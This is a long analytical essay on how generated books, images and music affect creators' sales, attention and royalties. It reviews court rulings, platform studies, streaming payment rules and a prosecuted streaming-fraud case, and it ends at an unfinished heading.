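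In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria took the theory of market dilution very seriously. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) recounts that he repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI-created content could flood the market. He ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not produced evidence of dilution. But he suggested that dilution could defeat a fair-use defence even when the training is "highly transformative", meaning that it uses the books for a very different purpose, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025).

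Two days earlier, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had rejected the idea. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. The case later ended in one of the largest settlements in American copyright history, but *Training on Trial* (2026) attributes this to Alsup's ruling on pirated copies, so the settlement doesn't show that dilution counts as a harm.

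An appeals court has since ruled against an AI company in a different kind of case. In September 2026, it held that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to use the legal publisher Thomson Reuters's summaries of points of law to train a competing research service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The ruling doesn't settle whether dilution counts against fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with the company whose material it had used, while a generated romance might take a sale from any of thousands of novels, and nobody can usually say which.

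The theory's next big test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside organizations, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of books "built on the backs of their own works". Unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved.

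Opponents of the theory answer that copyright protects an author from copying, not from competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over Julia Quinn's Bridgerton novels, copyright gives Quinn no right to keep those romances off the market unless they copy hers. Authors Alliance, a group that defends fair use, added that a rule made for AI would spread to other uses. Supporters of the theory don't usually claim that the competing romances are illegal. As Chakrabarty and colleagues put it, a company would be liable for copying books to train its model, and lost sales would count as part of the harm from that copying. The courts therefore have to decide whether it matters that companies copied the authors' own books to make the competition possible.

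Chhabria said he would want to know whether generated and human books compete in the same market, how much this affects sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow. The study of genre novels answers the first question convincingly, since both kinds appear in the same genres and reach the same rankings without labels. Its answer to the second is much less certain, because it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in demand. The third depends partly on the second, although generated books' rising share of sales suggests that competition is increasing.

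Authors who sue would also have to connect the lost sales to a particular company. Pangram can detect AI text, but the study doesn't identify which model wrote it. In the survey of 1,229 authors, 85 percent of those who used AI used ChatGPT, which would help a case against OpenAI more than one against Meta. Authors who sue might also need to show that training on books like theirs made the model better at writing saleable novels.

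To study what generated novels draw on, Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five or more words that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the words in the 50 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, 37.7 percent in the 50 highest-earning novels without AI text, and about 19 percent in a set of 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary awards. The overlap doesn't prove that a model copied any particular book. Since it is also high in human bestsellers, much of it may reflect how formulaic popular genre fiction is.

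## Evidence from images, commissions and artists' earnings

The stock-image marketplace announced a policy in December 2022 that kept generated images out of part of the site, which allows a test that is missing for books.

### A marketplace with two sets of rules

Goldberg and Lam divided the site into 1,841 markets, each made up of the images that come up for a search term such as "tennis ball". In 395 of these markets, the term is a brand such as Starbucks or Chanel. The company banned generated images from branded and news content, mainly because of copyright concerns.

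The branded markets indicate what would have happened elsewhere without the new policy. They share the site's design, fees and swings in demand, and before the announcement the two groups had followed similar trends. The researchers subtracted the change in branded markets from the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. If human uploads fell by 5 percent for brands and 20 percent for everything else, for example, the method would blame the policy for about 15 points of the fall. Goldberg's 2026 summary gives these estimates:

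| | All images | Human images |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Images sold | +82% | −28% |
| Average quality | +10% | +2% |

In the 2025 version of the study, "quality" means only how closely a new image resembles the ones buyers used to choose. The researchers trained a program on older images to predict from the picture alone whether it would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the program ranked the sold one higher about 72 percent of the time. The average quality of human images probably rose because weaker artists left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, though he wasn't sure whether the pressure on the others was a bad thing.

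For every 100 images the open markets would have sold without the policy, all made by humans, they sold about 182 with it, of which 72 were human-made and 110 generated. Only 28 of the generated sales replaced sales of human-made images, and the other 82 were new. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a similar effect as the "Christmas card problem". Someone who generates a picture for a Christmas card would probably never have hired an illustrator, so no illustrator loses a commission. But in the stock-image markets, generated images sold in such numbers that human artists lost more than a quarter of their sales, even though most generated sales didn't replace human ones.

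Congestion may have contributed to the loss. The human images on offer got better, but the ones people bought showed no clear improvement, and Goldberg and Lam take this as a sign that good human images had become harder to find. Adverse selection can't be the main cause, because neither deception nor price can explain the loss. Buyers could filter images by their labels, the company suspended artists it caught lying, and every image cost the same.

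The chance of a new human image selling probably fell by more than the 5 percent in Goldberg's summary. If human artists made 15 percent fewer images and each was 5 percent less likely to sell, their sales would fall by 19 percent, not 28. In the 2025 version, the share of new human images that found a buyer fell by 5.6 percentage points, against an average of about 33 percent, a drop of roughly a sixth. If the newer 5 percent figure is also in percentage points, a new human image became about 15 percent less likely to sell, which is consistent with the 28 percent fall in sales. The researchers could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times, so this measures income only approximately.

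Branded markets are a good but imperfect comparison. Before the policy, 82 percent of new images in branded markets sold, compared with 24 percent in the open markets. Some photographers may also have stopped photographing tennis balls and switched to Starbucks cups, which would raise output in the comparison group and exaggerate the estimated fall in the open markets. Goldberg and Lam got broadly similar results when they gave more weight to the branded markets whose images least resembled those in the open markets.

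The effect of the marketplace's policy is harder to separate from the effect of image generators in general. A newspaper that needs a photograph of a real Starbucks can't generate one, but a company that wants a picture of a tennis ball can now make its own, so human artists might have lost some sales even if the marketplace had refused every generated image. Goldberg and Lam doubt that many buyers left to make their own images, because buyers pay the site largely for images with reliable copyright. Total sales also grew, which supports their view.

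In the 2025 estimates, human output fell less in markets for pictures of people (by about 17 percent) than in the rest (by about 23 percent). The site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, and the researchers suggest that this helps photographers who work with real models stand out. Goldberg adds in a newer summary that generated images cluster around similar content, while human artists have moved into niches.

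### Lost attention on Pixiv

Most pictures on Pixiv are free to view, so illustrators there can lose viewers even if their sales don't fall. Kim and colleagues studied what happened after the October 3, 2022 launch of NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at drawing anime characters. By November, generated pictures made up about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. Comic characters need to keep the same face and clothes from panel to panel, and the tool couldn't do this reliably. The researchers therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

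Only about 0.5 percent of established illustrators switched to posting mostly generated work. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90 percent of the generated work. The newcomers who relied on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month each, roughly ten times as many as an established illustrator.

Over the next six months, established illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent fewer posts than expected from the trend among comic artists. The most prolific 1 percent cut back by about 15 percent, while the less prolific half uploaded 7 percent more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. Earlier studies on other sites had found falls of 21 to 38 percent, but these were among popular or highly productive artists, so the figures may not apply to the typical artist.

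Pixiv's users bookmark pictures they want to keep. New bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 percent relative to comics, a larger drop than in output. Bookmarks aren't income, but illustrators on Pixiv depend on attention to find people who will pay for a subscription or request a picture.

The losses were larger in series with more generated illustrations. For each series, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of generated illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Their estimates imply that at a ratio of 0.5 rather than 0.1, illustrations lost a further 38 percent of their bookmarks and illustrators cut their uploads by a further 6 percent. The bookmark result is statistically strong, but the upload result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

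Illustrators also tried to avoid competing with generated pictures. Tags that became popular with AI users, such as descriptions of a character's hair or clothes, had made up about a fifth of the tags used by the illustrators who relied on them most. After the launch, this share fell by about two percentage points. Illustrators whose usual series attracted the most generated pictures began to draw a slightly wider range of series. Both changes are small, and part of the fall in tag use might have happened anyway, because people chosen for an extreme habit tend to move back towards the average.

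Comics seem to be a fair comparison for uploads, since illustrators and comic artists had followed similar trends for eight months before the launch. They are less reliable for bookmarks, because the two groups had already diverged in the previous two months. The researchers point to the Comic Market of August 2022, a huge Japanese fair for self-published work, as a possible reason. It was the fair's first summer event since the pandemic, and comic artists probably advertised on Pixiv beforehand.

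A revival of such fairs could also distort one of the study's best-known results, that the flood seems to have hurt people who draw for money the most. Uploads fell by 14.3 percent among commercial illustrators, defined as those who linked to sites selling their work in more than half of their posts, and by 9.4 percent among other illustrators. But the study compares commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists. If we compare both groups of illustrators with non-commercial comic artists instead, the fall is about 4 percent for commercial illustrators and 9 percent for the others. The extra loss among commercial illustrators may therefore come from a good season for people who sell comics.

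Another flaw would make the comparison understate the damage. About a fifth of the comic artists also posted a lot of illustrations, so the generator probably affected them too. Illustrations lost the most bookmarks in the series with the most generated pictures. This pattern is better evidence than the 10.1 percent average, because a general boom in comics wouldn't explain it.

### Leaving before the flood arrives

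Artists can also upload less because of what a company announces, before they have lost anything to generated pictures. In March 2023, the Chinese site Lofter launched a tool that generated profile pictures, then withdrew it within days after artists protested. The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) reports that uploads by artists still fell by more than 15 percent and stayed down for at least six months. Graffiti Kingdom had banned generated art the month before, and uploads there rose even without generated pictures. According to the summary, the increase lasted about two months, though another of the research team's estimates shows a small increase lasting six.

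Lofter's tool was available too briefly for its pictures to have competed with artists for half a year. Only 7 percent of the complaints the researchers analysed were about how the tool worked, and the rest were about replacement, poor quality and copyright. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* concludes that artists were reacting to what the policy implied about Lofter's commitment to them and the competition they could expect. In NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*, the researchers say that such decisions tell people "how much their own skills and contributions will be valued". In this case, a loss of esteem reduced artists' output without a flood of generated pictures.

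On Lofter, popular artists and artists who also posted on other sites cut back the most, so some of the missing pictures may have appeared elsewhere.

The timing was similar on the stock-image marketplace, which announced its policy six months before putting it into force. Goldberg and Lam (2025) estimate that human output was about 14 percent lower during those six months and 20 percent lower afterwards. Most of the decline therefore came before the company had fully opened the site to generated images, so competition from images already on sale can't explain all of it. Some artists may have expected to lose sales, some may have felt insulted, and others may have started learning to use the tools, but the figures can't separate these reasons.

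### More commissions at lower prices

The most hopeful evidence comes from a leak of NovelAI's image generator, the same tool that hurt illustrators on Pixiv. Three days after its launch, hackers stole it and put it online for anyone to use free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses the leak to study Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers describe the picture they want, give a price range and choose among the artists who offer to make it. The paper compares orders for full-length anime characters, which NovelAI drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which the researchers thought NovelAI couldn't do well.

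The researchers report that the average price fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These figures can't all be right, because a 121 percent rise in orders with a 64 percent fall in price would reduce revenue by about 20 percent. They estimated the changes in logarithms and then read them as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Converted correctly, their estimates mean that the average price fell by 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by 76 percent.

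The favorable result is therefore stronger than reported. These figures cover every order that customers posted, including many that no artist completed, and they use the bottom of each customer's price range. By the same conversion, prices for completed orders alone fell 39 percent and revenue almost doubled.

The average price can fall without any artist charging less. Suppose customers used to place ten orders at 1,000 yuan each, and now also place 20 at 300 yuan each. The average price falls from 1,000 to 533 yuan, but the customers who ordered before still pay the same. Something like this seems to have happened on Mihuashi. Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use, while the average price of commercial orders fell by only about 9 percent.

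Artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97 percent of the completed orders. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that newcomers with AI didn't displace "genuine human creators". But the records don't show how anyone made the pictures, and established artists could download the stolen tool too. An artist who used it to finish three portraits in the time one used to take would do well at the lower price, while an artist who drew by hand would need customers still willing to pay the old price. The study shows that sellers earned more in total, but not that human work kept its value.

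The evidence is also thin. It covers less than five months after the leak and compares one category of picture with one other. If anime characters had become fashionable that autumn for some other reason, the extra orders would look like an effect of AI. Two categories are too few to calculate a meaningful margin of error, and the paper's margins of a few quadrillionths are implausibly small for any study of a market.

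Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers still needed artists because the tools of the time couldn't make small changes on request. Newer tools can often change one detail without altering the rest, so this limitation protects artists much less than it did in 2022.

### Freelance jobs since then

Research on larger freelance sites has mostly found falling demand for still images. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for image-creation jobs fell by 17 percent after image generators came out, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports double-digit falls in graphic design and 3D modelling from the same line of research, and a 30 percent fall in writing jobs. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI fared no better than others, and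 possibly worse.

An early study by Jing Liu and colleagues found fewer jobs in writing and coding but no such fall in image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) points out this conflict with the other findings. Differences in the tools studied may explain much of it. Liu and colleagues studied the effects of ChatGPT, which at first produced only text, while the 17 percent figure concerns image generators.

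The newest figures come from economists at OpenAI and the freelance site Upwork. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients pay freelancers to do. Their data give these shares of all job posts on Upwork:

| Type of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
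| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

People often use ChatGPT for the kinds of work that declined most on Upwork. Content writing accounts for 14.5 percent of the conversations in the sample and art and illustration for 5.9 percent, compared with 1 percent for video and animation. However, some kinds of work that are common in ChatGPT grew on Upwork. Content writing includes the kind of copywriting that many novelists rely on for income.

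These are shares, so they don't show whether the number of jobs rose or fell. Posts of all kinds declined between early 2023 and early 2025, and content-writing posts declined more than twice as fast. Video work's share may therefore have grown only because video work shrank less than the rest. The increase could also be temporary, if clients hire people for video mainly because the tools are still harder to use for finished films than for single pictures.

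Many freelancers use the same tools that they think are taking their work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, including 11 who worked in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI 15 minutes at most. If clients know this, they may expect to pay for only 15 minutes of work, and the designer might gain nothing from the time saved.

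### Why average earnings can hold steady

Artists' pay in the United States had not clearly fallen by 2024. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, the economist Christos Makridis summarizes his study in the Journal of Cultural Economics, which compared artistic occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or help with. Composers and music directors scored about 0.70, animators 0.54 and dancers 0.04. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings changed in much the same way in the more exposed occupations as in the less exposed ones. Some of the more exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023, but the differences were modest.

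The comparison may miss some of the damage to illustrators because its scores measure exposure to language models, not image generators. It would also miss a loss that affected all artists equally. Hourly pay can also fall even if annual earnings don't. In census data, which include freelancers, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but their hours rose more clearly and stayed high. The longer hours began in 2022, before most of these tools had spread, so AI may not be the cause.

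Even so, a collapse in American artists' pay would probably have shown up somewhere in these figures. But artists could lose a lot on particular platforms without their overall pay collapsing. An illustrator might earn $50,000 a year, including $2,000 from stock images. If those sales fall by 28 percent, she loses $560, or about 1 percent of her income, which would be almost impossible to detect in a national survey. An artist who earns all her income from stock images would lose 28 percent of it, but the survey may include few such artists.

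Averages also leave out people who quit. Imagine 100 illustrators, of whom 80 earn $60,000 and 20 earn $15,000, for an average of $51,000. If 15 of the lower earners quit, the average among the rest rises to about $57,000, even though illustrators' total earnings fall. The stock-image marketplace seems to have lost its weaker artists in this way. If many of them also left the profession, stable average earnings could hide considerable crowding out. Employment figures should then show it, but an illustrator who keeps the job title and finds half as much work still counts as employed.

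The studies also cover different people and periods. Makridis's payroll data leave out freelancers, the people most likely to sell through these sites. The data end in 2024, and *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) leaves open the possibility of larger changes as more people adopt the tools. The sites also draw sellers from around the world, so if American companies stop ordering logos from a designer in Bangladesh, her lost income won't appear in any American statistic.

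## Evidence from music streaming

Streaming services pay musicians by formula, so anyone who knows what share of plays goes to generated tracks can roughly estimate how much human musicians lose in royalties. For illustrators, it is hard to tell how much income has been lost to generated pictures, because they work for many clients on different terms.

### How the money is shared

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay pro rata, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The service puts part of its revenue into a pool, and

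payment to an artist = pool × (plays of her music ÷ plays of all music)

Kindle Unlimited's rule is the same, with pages in place of plays, so generated tracks that nobody plays cost musicians nothing.

A generated track that people do play costs human musicians money even if nobody plays it in place of human music. On the stock-image marketplace, most sales of generated images were extra sales, which took no income from human artists, but extra plays on a streaming service share the same pool of money. Suppose the pool holds $1 million and subscribers play 100 million human tracks, so each play earns 1 cent. Some subscribers then start playing generated music while they sleep, which adds 3 million plays in hours that used to be silent. The same $1 million now pays 0.97 cents per play, and human musicians lose about $29,000. They would avoid this loss only if generated music enlarged the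 pool by bringing in new subscribers.

The main alternative to pro-rata payment is user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's money among the artists she plays. SoundCloud has adopted it, according to York University's *The Battle of the Streaming Giants*. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $7. One plays 100 songs, all by the same folk singer, and the other plays 600 generated sleep tracks. Pro-rata payment gives the singer $2 and the maker of the sleep tracks $12, while user-centric payment gives them $7 each.

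User-centric payment would reduce some human musicians' income too. *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, which used 890 million plays from a French service, found that superstars and the least popular artists would be among those who lose the most. User-centric payment also wouldn't help a singer whose fans switched to generated songs, since the fans' subscription money would go to the makers of those songs.

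### Deezer's figures

The French service Deezer publicly labels generated music, and says it is the only streaming platform to do so. In October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The figure had been 75,000 in April and about 10,000 a little over a year earlier (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, 2026). But these tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of plays. Deezer also found that up to 85 percent of the plays they received in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. It doesn't pay royalties on the fake plays it detects.

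If generated tracks get 3 percent of plays, they can receive at most 3 percent of a pro-rata pool. If Deezer catches and excludes 85 percent of those plays, their share falls to about 0.45 percent. With 1 percent of plays and the same exclusion rate, it is about 0.15 percent. A singer who would otherwise earn €2,000 a year from streaming would lose €60 in the worst of these cases and €3 in the mildest. Even €60 may matter to her, since 77 percent of the musicians surveyed for the Oxford Internet Institute's *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era* earned less than €10,000 a year from music. But the loss is small compared with the 28 percent fall in sales of human stock images.

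The calculation combines a fraud rate from 2025 with a share of plays from 2026. If only half the plays were fraudulent in 2026, generated music would take up to about 1.5 percent of the pool. The figures also come from one service, Deezer, which reduces generated tracks' share of plays by keeping them out of its recommendations. Its detector recognizes only songs made with certain tools, according to Michigan Public (2025), so it may undercount them. But Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies and benefits if they take the problem seriously.

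### What Spotify's play counts add

The nearest thing to a measurement of lost income comes from the University of Chicago. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, matched tracks released on Spotify since January 2024 with Deezer's labels and succeeded for about 41 million of them. Generated tracks rose from under 1 percent of weekly releases in January 2024 to over 40 percent by November 2025. Few of them found an audience:

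| Plays from January to May 2026 | Generated tracks | Human tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for Spotify to show a count | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| At least 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

The researchers estimate from these counts that generated tracks received about 0.3 percent of Spotify's royalties, or $13.4 million in five months. Deezer's figures imply a range of 0.15 to 0.45 percent, which includes this estimate, but the two results aren't independent because both rely on Deezer's detector. The researchers also followed a fixed set of tracks, which leaves out many newer ones, and treated all plays as equally valuable wherever the listener lived. The true share may well be higher now, but it would have to grow tenfold to reach 3 percent.

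So far, the flood has diluted musicians' royalties very little, but it has also given people little reason to stop uploading. Wu and colleagues calculate that someone who spends $100 on a year of a music generator and $26 on distribution can put 6,000 songs on sale, which works out to a cost of about two cents each. Generated tracks make up 5.1 percent of a catalogue of about 186 million, or roughly 9.5 million tracks. Dividing $13.4 million among them gives about $1.40 each, some 70 times the cost.

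Earnings varied widely around that average. Only 7 percent of generated tracks earned anything, and three quarters of those earned less than $10. The researchers classed anyone who released at least 30 generated tracks a month as a slop artist, and most slop artists earned nothing in January 2026. Slop artists made up under 3 percent of the artists using AI, but by October 2025 they were releasing more than half of the generated music. Their tracks became hits less than a third as often as those of other AI users. Still, a person who has paid $126 can recover it with one modest success. In the congestion model of junk mail, senders keep adding messages until the average return falls to the cost of sending, and music seems to be a long way from that point.

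The same data suggest that Spotify's recommendations don't lead many listeners from human music to generated music, which limits one way generated tracks could take attention from human musicians. For 84 percent of the human tracks in its main network of recommendations, Spotify had never recommended a generated track to follow them, while 93 percent of generated tracks led to other generated ones. Listeners also show less loyalty to generated acts. After a human musician's first big hit, the typical number of daily plays for her later songs was 16 times that of her earlier ones, compared with five times for AI users.

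### How to fake an audience

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran the best-known streaming fraud from 2017 to 2024. It worked like this:

1. Smith needed far more songs than he had written. He got hundreds of thousands of generated ones with the help of an AI music company's chief executive, according to The Record's *Man pleads guilty to $8 million AI-generated music scheme*.
2. He bought fake email addresses in bulk and paid people to register accounts with them. At times he had as many as 10,000 active.
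3. Software made the accounts play his songs continuously, hiding their location and spreading the plays across thousands of tracks.
4. The services counted the plays as real and paid him from the pool.

In 2017 Smith estimated that his bots could play 661,440 songs a day and earn over $1.2 million a year, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*. That is half a cent a play. Spread over 100 songs, the plays would have come to about 6,600 a day for each, which would look odd for an unknown singer, but over 100,000 songs they would have come to fewer than seven. Generating songs cheaply makes it affordable to hide bot plays this way. Smith needed a company's help to get his catalogue, whereas anyone can now get thousands of songs a year with a subscription.

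Pro-rata payment makes the bots profitable. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, of which $7 goes into the pool, and the average subscriber plays 700 songs. Each play earns 1 cent, so a bot earns back its subscription with 1,000 plays. A bot that plays 7,000 songs brings in nearly $70, most of it from other people's subscriptions. Under user-centric payment, it could never recover more than its own $7. Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* that the same protection holds however many fake users a fraudster creates.

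Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends the pro-rata system. If a service can detect every account that plays much more than a normal listener, fraud is unprofitable. Even if it can't, fraud has a limit, because every fake play lowers what the next one earns. But by Yu's formula, if bots in this example could each play 7,000 songs a month undetected, fraud could stay profitable until fake plays outnumbered real ones by nearly 20 to 1. Services therefore still have to rely mainly on detection to limit fraud.

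In late 2023 Spotify announced that tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays would earn nothing and that it would charge for fraudulent plays, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025). The threshold applies to plays over 12 months and limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays across songs. It would not have stopped Smith, because at 661,440 plays a day he could have kept about 241,000 songs above it. The threshold also denies payment to human musicians with tiny audiences.

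The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some streaming royalties in the United States, eventually questioned how Smith could produce so much music so quickly. He and his representatives denied that the music was AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On October 6 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He must also forfeit more than $8 million and spend two years under supervision after his release.

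Streaming fraud doesn't require generated music. A Danish court convicted a man who had used bots to play just 689 tracks, and an appeal court later raised his sentence to 24 months. Fraud also doesn't show that listeners value human songs less, since nobody was listening to Smith's songs. It lowers musicians' earnings by diverting money that real subscribers paid, and better detection could restore that money even if listeners' tastes stayed the same.

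### Generated acts with real listeners

Some generated music does attract people. The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and reached more than 850,000 monthly listeners. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) reports that the band's self-described creator revealed in July that it was wholly AI-generated. The software company Kapwing estimates that the biggest AI acts have earned $6.1 million from 2.3 billion plays and views on Spotify and YouTube, according to Bandwagon's *AI artists have earned an estimated US$6.1 million on Spotify & YouTube*. Kapwing used public counts, which don't show how many of the plays were genuine.

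Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74 percent thought they had none. These were different groups of people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many have AI-generated songs in their collections without realizing it.

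The 57 percent figure includes anyone with even one generated track among their saved songs. If everyone had 500 saved songs and generated tracks were scattered among them at random, only about one song in 590 would have to be generated to produce that figure. It is therefore compatible with generated music's tiny share of royalties.

Charts, however, have a fixed number of places, so a generated song that enters one pushes a human song down. In January 2026, Sweden's official chart excluded a generated song. The American music magazine Billboard uses Deezer's detector to check whether songs on its charts are generated, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. In the eight-country survey, 60 percent of streaming users wanted fully generated tracks kept out of the major charts. A musician who loses a chart place may lose little money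 from the pool that month, but she loses publicity that could have brought her new listeners.

### What the services do about it

Among the large services, Deezer has done the most to limit generated music without banning it. It began labelling albums in June 2025, and by August 2026 it had kept 42 million tracks out of its recommendations. In July 2026 it announced it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). It plans to let users hide generated music from search results by the end of the year.

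Spotify focuses on abuse. In 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks, equal to over a quarter of the 256 million in its catalogue that summer. Wu and colleagues report that Spotify is working with distributors on disclosure and introducing a badge for verified artists, but has no plans to apply its own labels to generated music or exclude it from recommendations. Apple Music has announced labels for generated music, which rely on distributors to identify it. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has banned generated music. YouTube's chief executive made "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026, according to a headline cited in *Dream machine*.

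Rules look weak when they depend on distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' songs to the services. Wu and colleagues submitted eight generated songs to each of 11 distributors. Five of the distributors prohibited AI music, but four of those approved all eight songs and the fifth approved one. None of the five identified any song as generated. Deezer's detector did well in the researchers' tests, but compressing a recording or shifting its pitch could fool it. Training it on altered recordings made it harder to fool.

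### Forecasts and measurements

The most alarming figures about musicians' income are forecasts. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned a study with the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. It also predicted that generated music would by then account for 20 percent of streaming platforms' revenue, according to MusicRadar's *By 2028 AI music is projected to account for 20 percent*. CISAC campaigns for tighter regulation of AI, and its forecast assumes that current rules stay in place.

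Generated music's share of royalties would have to double about six times in less than three years to grow from 0.3 percent in early 2026 to 20 percent in 2028. Generated uploads to Deezer have grown almost that fast, rising about ninefold between early 2025 and October 2026. Listening has not clearly grown, since Deezer put generated music at 1 to 3 percent of plays in both April and October. But that range is wide enough to hide a considerable increase, and better generators could attract more listeners.

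No study seems to have tracked human musicians' incomes as generated tracks multiplied, or compared musicians who faced more competition from them with those who faced less. A good study would have to look beyond streaming, because a composer who writes background music for adverts loses a fee when a client generates the tune instead, and that loss wouldn't show up in play counts.

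## Whether people value human effort for itself, and whether imitation drains meaning

Many people on Deezer seem to have AI-generated songs in their playlists without knowing it. Musicians might win these listeners back by telling them the songs are AI-generated, depending on how much the listeners care whether a person made the music.

In Spence's model, buyers care about effort only as evidence of quality, so it stops mattering once they can judge the work for themselves. But people may also value effort for its own sake. Most chess fans still prefer to watch people play, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. If romance readers feel the same way, our novelist's year of work will keep its value for them however good generated novels become.

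### The effort heuristic

Psychologists use the name "effort heuristic" for the habit of judging a work by the labour behind it. It comes from three experiments by Kruger and colleagues (2004) in *The effort heuristic*. The researchers showed everyone the same works but gave people different figures for how long they had taken to make:

| Work | Shorter time | Longer time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
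| A poem | 4 hours | 18 hours | People who believed the longer time liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it |
| Two abstract paintings | 4 hours | 26 hours | People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer |
| Medieval armour | 15 hours | 110 hours | People who believed the longer time rated the armour higher, especially if they saw a blurry picture |

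The blurry pictures help separate the two reasons. Someone who admires a blacksmith's labour for its own sake should admire it just as much in a sharp picture, but the hours mattered more when people couldn't see the armour well. This suggests that they were using effort to guess at quality. That explanation fits less neatly with the finding that self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did, although they should have been better at judging the paintings directly.

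The findings have held up only in part. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiments on paintings and the poem, and confirmed the result only for paintings. A revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. People in the painting experiment compared two works, and effort may be more useful for choosing between works than for judging one alone.

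Effort can even lower people's opinion of a work. In three experiments in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, undergraduates rated 20 drawings from a test of everyday creativity lower when they believed the drawings had taken more effort. Perhaps they thought anyone who struggled over a simple sketch must lack talent. If people valued effort for itself, it should have raised these ratings too.

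People may value visible effort even when a machine does the work. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which people preferred human art to computer-made art, but their bias shrank when they watched videos of robots physically making the pictures.

### One story with two labels

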